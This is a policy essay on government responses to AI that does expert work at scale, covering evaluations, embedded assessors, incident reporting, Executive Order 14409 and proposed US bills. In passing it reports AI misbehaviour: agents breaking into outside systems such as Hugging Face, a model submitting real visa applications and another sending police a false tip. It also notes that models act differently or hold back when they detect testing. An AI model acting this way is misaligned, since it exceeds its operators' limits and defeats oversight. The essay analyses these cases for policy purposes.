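# How governments should respond to AI that does expert work at scale

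## What changes when expert work can be copied

Expert-level cognitive labour at scale means many copies of an AI doing the work of trained specialists at once, for the cost of running the computers. That work already includes writing software, proving theorems, finding flaws in computer networks and improving AI itself, and it may come to include designing weapons. Some governments test AI models for dangerous abilities or want to approve them before release, and some restrict the sale of advanced chips. Proposals range from a deliberate slowdown to agreements between rival powers.

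Most of these measures stem from an old fact about security, that specialists are scarce. A good hacker or weapons chemist takes years to train, does one job at a time, expects to be paid, and may refuse or go to the police. Few criminal groups could assemble a thousand of them, and no state could do it within a week. This scarcity protected governments without their needing a policy for it. AI weakens that protection, and people in this field disagree mainly about how far and how fast.

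### Models, weights, compute and agents

An AI model is a program that its developer trains instead of writing line by line. The developer feeds it huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Those numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a file. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. The companies behind the most capable models, called frontier models, mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

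Compute means the specialised chips, and the time on them, needed to train and run AI. Anyone with a model's weights and enough compute can run the model. This is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks which companies use the world's AI chips as well as which ones own them. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with little or no human input. For example, a model that explains how to test a network for weak points when used as a chatbot can run the test itself when used as an agent with the right tools.

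A hospital that wants a second surgeon has to find another person who has gone through the whole training. An AI developer pays to train a model once, then pays only for the compute to run each additional copy. The chips that trained the model can also run it, so both the copies and the hardware they need are available the day training ends.

### A country of geniuses

The best-known picture of where this could lead comes from *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a new country appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and they think ten times as fast as people in other countries. The adviser has to assess the situation.

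Amodei's adviser has five worries. The newcomers might have hostile aims of their own. If they instead follow orders, as mercenaries do, terrorists might hire some of them. A dictator or a rogue company might control all of them and use them to dominate everyone else. Even a peaceful country of newcomers might wreck the economy by outcompeting it. The speed of change might also destabilise societies in ways nobody has anticipated. Amodei thinks a competent official would probably report the most serious threat to national security in a century, "possibly ever".

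The story depends on a definition of "powerful AI" that combines several separate assumptions. Amodei supposes a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone for days or weeks. He also supposes that the compute used to train it can run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, and that the copies can work separately or together. Any of these assumptions could be false while the others are true. Amodei grants that AI may not advance nearly so fast, and writes that he does not mean anything in the essay "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Some of the coverage was less careful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reported the essay for Fortune under a headline that credited every AI cluster with the brainpower of 50 million Nobel winners.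 Amodei expects a cluster to run millions of copies, and uses the 50 million figure for the population of the imaginary country.

A datacentre of AIs differs from a country in several ways. It lacks a country's territory, farms and army, and it has an owner, an electricity supply and staff who can switch it off. The AIs have no bodies, and Amodei accepts that they may have to wait for physical processes. An experiment on living cells, for example, can't run faster than the cells do. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei answers that a hostile AI country could take over connected devices and infrastructure or build robots. That is possible, but the AIs would have to succeed at a good deal before they had any robots.

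Copies of one model are more unified than fifty million people, who quarrel, defect and leak. The copies share the same weights, so a flaw that makes one misbehave in some situation will tend to make all of them misbehave in it. This uniformity also helps the adviser, who can learn a good deal about all the copies by testing one.

In the analogy, a single country also faces a world without comparable help. But several companies sell models of similar strength to defenders and attackers alike, and anyone who wanted open-weight models already has copies. An adviser who takes the analogy literally will look for one government to deter or bargain with, and may overlook thousands of small owners. AI abilities also arrive gradually and unevenly, in mathematics and software well before most other fields. This gives a government time to test and adjust, but it also means that the alarming report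 will not arrive on any one day. Amodei sells this technology, so he has a commercial interest in readers believing that it is powerful.

### How many workers fit in a datacentre

The number 50 million is an invention, but a rough estimate of the real number is possible. Divide the total output of a datacentre per hour by the output of one expert per hour, then correct for the fact that machines do not go home:

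$$W = \frac{Q}{q} \times \frac{H_m}{H_w}$$

Here W is the number of worker-equivalents, Q is the datacentre's hourly output, q is an expert's hourly output, and H_m and H_w are the hours that machines and people work in a week. If machines work 168 hours and people work 40, H_m/H_w is 4.2.

Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Epoch AI estimates that one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 output tokens a second. At that rate, a datacentre with 1,000 such racks would produce 1.44 trillion tokens an hour. Nvidia had sold 48,000 racks of this generation by the end of 2025.

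The expert's output is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a calculation from October 2025, gives two ways to convert an hour of human work into tokens. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 30,000 tokens an hour. The second uses software tasks that the testing organisation METR had timed human programmers doing. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. The second rate is better grounded because it measures finished work, though it covers only software.

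The figure of 400,000 tokens a second holds when the model reads about 8,000 tokens per request. Agents on long tasks read far more, including files, earlier steps and error messages. With 128,000 tokens per request, Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's chips of this type drops from 20 billion output tokens a second to 500 million, a fortieth. Applying the same factor to the imaginary datacentre gives the right-hand column below.

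| Tokens per hour of expert work | Worker-equivalents, short requests | Worker-equivalents, long requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 200 million | 5 million |
| 100,000 | 60 million | 1.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 6 million | 150,000 |

Estimates for the same building range from a mid-sized city's workforce to more workers than the United States has. The length of the requests matters most, changing the estimate by a factor of 40. The exchange rate changes it by a factor of 33 across its full range and 10 within the METR figures. Working hours hardly matter. The bottom right of the table is probably more realistic for agents that complete long tasks, and even there the workforce is larger than that of most ministries. Epoch AI used OpenAI's actual hardware and traffic in 2025 to estimate 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method,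 which divides the computing power of OpenAI's chips by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

So the method yields an order of magnitude at best, and the word "worker" overstates what it measures. Epoch AI counts only work on tasks that the model can do. On any other task, the number of worker-equivalents is zero, however many racks there are. The formula also leaves out the people who have to check the results. If a person needed six minutes to check each hour's worth of machine work, 6 million worker-equivalents would require 600,000 people checking full time, and the supply of checkers would limit output long before the supply of chips did.

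Copying expert work is attractive because it costs much less than hiring people. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it, and that the same job costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5. The world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is more than tripling each year, but demand appears to be growing faster, at about ten times a year. A government or a criminal who wants a million digital workers will therefore have to outbid many ordinary customers for the chips.

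### What agents have done by late 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that settles one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for roughly 90 years nobody could show whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that such a flow can break down within a finite time. It includes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the figures as 10,000 agents and 88 hours. That makes 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year, in less than four days. Quanta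 Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted a controversy around the result.

An agent-hour is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's time, and nobody knows how many of the 10,000 agents contributed anything. But this hardly matters with Lean, because a machine can reject failed attempts at almost no cost. The six-minute check in the earlier example is no longer needed, so adding agents keeps helping almost without limit.

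Software comes next, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI developers. Usage figures are also large, though it is less clear what they measure. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to around 1 million output tokens per employee per day. At the METR exchange rate, that would equal between one and ten extra hours of expert work per employee per day. Ten hours would mean that Meta had more than doubled its workforce without hiring anyone, which is hard to believe. Much of this output is probably work that Meta would never have paid a specialist to do.

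Agents have done much worse on tasks where no machine can check the answer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a trial in which frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, where the researcher must decide what to try and what the results mean. The agents produced papers, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. This is one early trial, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models. It fits what they call a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

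The gap between verifiable and unverifiable tasks offers limited comfort for security. Breaking into a computer is verifiable, because the intruder either gets in or does not, and so is much of the engineering in AI research. Statecraft, military planning and most of the work Amodei's statesmen would do are not verifiable.

### How fast the effects arrive

Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but they disagree with Amodei about how quickly the world will change as a result. They argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than capability will.

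Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. A thousandfold increase in candidate drugs would mostly produce a longer queue for trials. Kapoor and colleagues go further than many sceptics by asking whether testing itself could become faster. They argue that people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle neglect this question, as do people who treat present institutions as fixed.

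In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes can be fatal, AI is adopted decades after it is invented, often for good reason. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

Amodei sees the same slowness as a danger, because the slow institution he has in mind is the government. He expects the country of geniuses to exist if the trend of improvement with more compute lasts only another year or two, and Congress can take several years to pass a law. The legislation he has since proposed therefore aims at the developers of frontier models, while Kapoor and colleagues put most weight on resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents.

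The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because bottlenecks do not slow everyone equally. A hospital needs a budget, a contract, staff training and perhaps a regulator's consent before it can use an AI system on its records, but a criminal can use one to steal those records without any of these. The argument from slow organisations is therefore strong for the benefits of AI and for most economic effects, but weak for hacking, where the attacker adopts a tool in an afternoon and the victim takes months to install the defence. Weapons fall somewhere between, since a group that has expert advice must still obtain materials, equipment and skilled people. A government that accepts Kapoor and colleagues' argument on medicine can consistently, and probably should, side with Amodei on computer security.

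### Where the danger comes from

Amodei's adviser has five worries. One, economic disruption, is mainly a matter for tax and labour policy, and another, indirect effects, is too vague to regulate. The other three are the dangers that security measures address.

Criminals and terrorists gain skilled help, which used to be scarce, without the risk that a human accomplice would inform on them. They rarely own datacentres but may not need them. By the arithmetic above, a single rack on long tasks would supply between 150 and 1,500 worker-equivalents, and using a model over the internet requires only an account. Deterrence works badly against people who are hard to identify, but governments can try to keep the most dangerous abilities from them or make their targets harder to attack.

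Rival states can afford the chips, employ their own scientists and already have weapons programmes, so for them AI multiplies an existing workforce. The fear is that one state could pull so far ahead that it can disarm or coerce the others, and that the others might do something dangerous to prevent it. Threats and treaties are at least possible with states, because states can be located and have something to lose. Amodei has the same worry about powerful companies, and the reasoning also applies to a government that uses this workforce against its own citizens.

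The remaining danger is that AI systems may act against their instructions, even when no enemy is involved. A model may pursue a task by means its operator never intended, as when several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. It may also have picked up aims in training that nobody noticed. Copying makes such faults worse because a fault in the weights is present in every running copy, including any the owner has set to monitor the others, whereas one employee's dishonesty is not automatically shared by the rest of the staff.

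## How governments find out what AI systems can do

The company that trains a model is the first to learn what the model can do. A government that waits for the company's announcement learns at the same time as everyone else, including criminals. The announcement contains only what the company chose to publish, and officials have no way to check it. They need stronger evidence than a company's description of its own product if they want to restrict a model or tell hospitals to prepare for attacks, because those decisions may be challenged.

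In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest US banks that same day, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. Bessent had some warning, since he and Vice President JD Vance had questioned technology executives before the release. But banks can take months to find and repair flaws in their software, so an earlier meeting would have helped them a lot.

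Officials can learn more, and sooner, if they test models themselves, place observers inside AI companies, or require the companies to report what goes wrong. They also need staff who understand what they learn.

### From a threat to a score

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. The testers first have to define a narrow threat, such as an untrained criminal using the model to break into a mid-sized company's network. They then build tasks that stand in for the threat, such as retrieving a hidden file from a practice network with planted flaws. Human specialists attempt the same tasks to set an expert baseline for success rate and working time. The testers give the model the tools an attacker would have, run it many times and record how often it succeeds. Finally, they compare its success rate with a threshold fixed in advance. A score above the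 threshold requires a response, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

Errors can enter at every step. A model looks more dangerous than it is if the practice network has no defenders, and safer than it is if the testers did not think to give it a useful tool. Even when the score is precise, the threshold is a judgement about acceptable risk.

Cheap copies create a further problem, because an attacker can try many times and may need to succeed only once. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

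$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 1 per cent of runs. A tester who makes 100 runs has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no success and may report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who makes 500 runs has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who sees only failures in n runs can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is below about 3/n. These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances somewhat, because identical copies tend to fail in identical ways. On a real network, hundreds of failed attempts might also alert the defenders. Even so, a low average score gives little reassurance when a model can retry the task many times.

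A test result also applies only to the model tested. If the next model goes from failing most tasks to passing most of them, a threshold set at the point of danger gives no time to prepare. Developers therefore also set a lower, early warning threshold, but people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, so a government that relied on it would have received this warning sixteen weeks after the date it concerned.

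### A trial in a real laboratory

Tests can also exaggerate a danger, especially when the dangerous work is physical. Language models do well on written biology questions, which suggests that a beginner could use one to do work that normally takes a trained scientist. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with help from AI models or with only the internet on laboratory tasks that together resemble one way of producing a virus.

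In the AI group, 5.2 per cent of participants (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the internet group. The difference is not statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A tenfold boost is therefore very unlikely, but the results are compatible with a doubling or a small reduction. So few people finished the core set that the main comparison was unlikely to detect a modest effect.

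The novices did their laboratory work in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared the following February. By then the models in the trial were out of date, and those of late 2026 are far stronger. Trials on people generally have this problem. They measure what officials want to know, but for a model that its developers have already replaced. A written test takes days and can cover every new model, but it measures something else. A government that has both can use the occasional trial to learn how far to trust its tests. This trial gives it some reason to discount high scores on written biology questions, but not high scores in hacking, where the test is much closer to the real task.

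### Government testers

In the United States, two agencies do most of this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with the frontier developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of abilities that matter for national security, including hacking and biology. It has also evaluated foreign models such as China's DeepSeek V4. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, and it has some of the government's best hackers. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models the government should review for cyber capabilities.

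The order gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role, and in June 2026 Horizon described CAISI's future in evaluation as an open question. OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluating. There are reasonable arguments for both the NSA and a civilian agency. The NSA can test a model against secret knowledge of how real attackers work, and developers would have trouble fooling it. But it tends to keep its results secret, so the hospitals and power companies that most need a warning may get one that is late or incomplete. It also spies on foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that finds flaws in software. The national laboratories could also do the evaluating, since they have nuclear and biological specialists and can handle classified work.

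The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the British science ministry, also tests frontier models, mostly American ones. Like CAISI, it needs the companies' consent. Government evaluators are among the few sources that brought recent misbehaviour by AI agents to light, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Outside testers, including governments, usually see a model under test conditions, and models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI, which demonstrated that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. A model may therefore act with more restraint in a test than at work, or hold back and look less capable than it is. Better test questions only partly solve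 this. Testers also need records that only the company has, showing how it trained the model and how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to staff from METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers and some has commercial value. Outsiders examine the material and publish their conclusions instead.

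OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR's team at Anthropic has six members and stressed that the company cannot veto what they publish.

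| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Training, evaluation and internal use of models, within agreed limits | A handful of models, selected tests, records of past runs |
| Company's power over the report | May redact non-public information | May redact confidential information and ask for a delay | The same, and no publication of results on internal-only models |

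Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose these redactions, so readers at least know that the evidence exists and roughly what kind it is.

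METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in it that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since details of how AI speeds up research are especially valuable to competitors. If so, companies will redact most heavily the evidence that governments most need to see.

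The restriction on internal-only models in Transluce's agreement is worse for governments. Companies use their newest models internally before they sell them, so warnings about these models would be the most useful. Transluce will examine at least one, but its findings will go only to OpenAI and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's published terms don't give governments a copy. Transluce is candid about this restriction. It also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, that OpenAI must approve its staff, and that it takes no payment. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

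Critics had expected more from OpenAI's programme. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before it talks substantively with employees the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such arrangements yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, but judged that it does not meet Altman's pledge, and both judgements seem right.

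Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticizes even the stronger Anthropic version. He argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the industry (which METR discloses), and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, so the ties have not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the state and the banks cannot remove them.

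### Reporting when something goes wrong

Evaluators test AI systems to find problems in advance, while incident reports cover what has already happened. Until recently, the public learned of AI incidents mostly when a company, a victim or a researcher chose to disclose them, because the laws that existed captured few incidents. GovAI notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require that the lessons be routinely shared with other developers.

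The US federal government was still at an early stage in May 2026. Raunak and Cihon (2026) were "sketching the problem space" in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the federal standards agency NIST and from CAISI. In October the White House set up an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

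The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This opened a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. According to a White House account, though, the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

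A day later NIST, the NSA and the federal cyber defence agency CISA published voluntary guidance on what to report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that its central term, "control incident", means an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed, as when an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice form submitted visa applications on a live government website. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the agencies treat the attacker as the main cause and do not count the event as a control incident. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one. The agencies also ask companies to keep logs that nobody can alter, to find the root cause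 and to strengthen controls before restarting the system.

Including near-misses is sensible, because serious accidents are rare and a regulator who waits for them will learn slowly. But it also adds to the information that companies would rather keep out of court. A candid report records what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, all of which a plaintiff's lawyer could use against the company. GovAI proposes to pilot safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and honestly. A negligent company could gain protection just by reporting promptly, so GovAI also proposes independent investigation of serious cases and checks that the company has made the repairs.

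Detecting incidents quickly may matter more than reporting them quickly. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by only days, because most of the two months or more passed before anyone at the company knew. A duty to keep and examine logs is probably more useful than a notification deadline.

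The newest commitments from AI companies have deadlines. On 3 December the task force met the six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the companies undertook to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December to monitor model safety. By the same date they will announce how they plan to introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

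As of 6 December all of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no set date by which they must finish anything (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Anthropic has already presented its work with METR alongside the accord's pledge on outside auditors, and OpenAI has presented its pilot as fulfilling its commitments there, so both may be able to meet the deadline without hiring anyone new. The deadline matters more for a signatory without such an arrangement, but that company will still choose its own auditor.

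### People who can read the results

A report on a model's hacking abilities is of little use to a government office if nobody there can judge it. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law and AI, examines what would happen if the US government needed many people with this expertise at once. It outlines seven plausible crises in the next two to five years, including AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and the use of a model to design a biological agent. Federal hiring typically takes months, which is too slow for a crisis in which days would matter.

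The government has capable teams, but they are often small and overstretched, and most of the expertise is in companies, universities and non-profit organisations. Existing law lets the government borrow outside experts, for example through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act or short-term consultant appointments, but candidates must also get security clearances and pass conflict-of-interest checks, which can be slow. The institute's main recommendation is that the government do this slow work early, by creating a National AI Reserve Corps of experts who already hold clearances and by signing contracts in advance that it can activate when needed. The institute also wants faster clearance, wider hiring powers, better recruiters and an inventory of the experts whom agencies already employ.

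The administration has adopted part of this. Horizon reports that in a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Office of Personnel Management to create a vetted reserve of outside AI experts. Scott Kupor, who heads the office, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were losing people. CISA, which would help hospitals and utilities through a wave of attacks, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

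Conflicts of interest are harder to remove than delays. Many of the people who best understand a frontier model work for its developer, own shares in it, or hope to work there. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of these experts, but a looser rule could leave a company's employees judging its risks during an emergency. A reserve could let reservists assess any company except their own, though they would then be judging their employer's competitors.

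An emergency reserve also leaves the everyday work undone. METR has six evaluators at Anthropic. To place as many in each of the six companies that signed the accord, the government would need 36 people with rare skills. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of Executive Order 14409, has only a few dozen staff.

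## Approval before release, and the power to block a model

None of the testers described so far can stop a company from releasing a model. To do that, a government needs a law or some other leverage over the company. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a government review of certain models before release. Developers can choose whether to take part, but at least one has waited for permission.

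### The review under Executive Order 14409

An executive order tells federal agencies what to do and cannot by itself create new duties for a private company. The review in this one concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it. Under the official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark (a secret set of tests of cyber capability) and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer that takes part then goes through five steps:

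1. The developer asks the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any outside partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.
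5. The developer releases the model to everyone else.

The order has no rule for what happens if officials dislike what they find. It gives them no power to refuse and no deadline for an answer. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, noted that an earlier draft included a request for up to 90 days of government access, so the final version is much less demanding at the third step. But it sets no limit on the fourth, so a model can stay with trusted partners for as long as the government asks and the developer agrees.

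OpenAI's GPT-5.6 waited at that fourth step. In its launch announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. It said it was starting, at the government's request, with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Altman called the limited release "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

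The public does not know what GPT-5.6 scored, or whether officials had a finished benchmark to score it on. Officials cleared the model 24 days before the benchmark was due. The administration was evidently willing to hold a model back before the deadline for deciding how to judge one.

### How a voluntary scheme came to resemble a licence

The order states that nothing in its review section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An agency therefore cannot cite the order as legal authority for a licence, but an official can still ask a company to delay a release, and the company may decide it had better agree.

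The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary only in name, because OpenAI had watched the administration use export controls against its competitor Anthropic. It says the July clearance made government approval of frontier releases an established practice. Conner (2026) likewise called the arrangement "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. The evidence that OpenAI agreed because of the export controls is circumstantial. It may have had other reasons, since it also sells to the government and would have looked reckless if criminals had misused a model that officials had asked it to hold. The term "licensing" fits whatever the motive, because OpenAI showed its product to officials, delayed the launch when they asked and went ahead when they agreed, which is how a licence works for an applicant.

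Applicants for an ordinary licence usually also get published criteria, written reasons and a chance to appeal, but developers under this review get none of these. Under its standard closing provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose model sits in review for months cannot use it to demand an answer. As of 13 October the administration had not published the framework that implements the review. Conner's open questions included which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute mostly tests American models.

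The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch an error. It also points out that the order has no criteria for trusted partners. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train models to do well or badly on a published one, and attackers could learn from it what the NSA considers possible. There is much less reason to keep a water company from knowing how to qualify for early access.

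As a remedy, the Federation proposes that NIST publish criteria for partners and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and cleared staff. However, they would be designated by the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be better placed to notice a technical mistake than to resist pressure from above.

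In September 2026 the administration added another voluntary measure, the accord that the heads of six AI companies signed at the White House. Neither the accord nor the December commitments that followed give officials a say in whether a model goes on sale. The accord also does not apply to companies that did not sign it, which is one reason Senator Adam Schiff wanted a law. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that Congress should require every company to have them.

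### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for turning this practice into law. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Schiff announced his MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan had published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, four months after she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

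*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three for the newsletter Transformer. The table combines that comparison with a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The penalties in the original bill come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). "None reported" means that Hashim and colleagues mention no such provision, though the bill may contain one.

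| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Commerce Department, through CAISI | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Approval before release | No general licence reported, but models must meet government standards | Yes | No, and no binding federal safety standards |
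| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties and liability | Civil penalties; developers liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties | None reported | In the July version, up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Start date | Emergency power almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | None reported | None reported |
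| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

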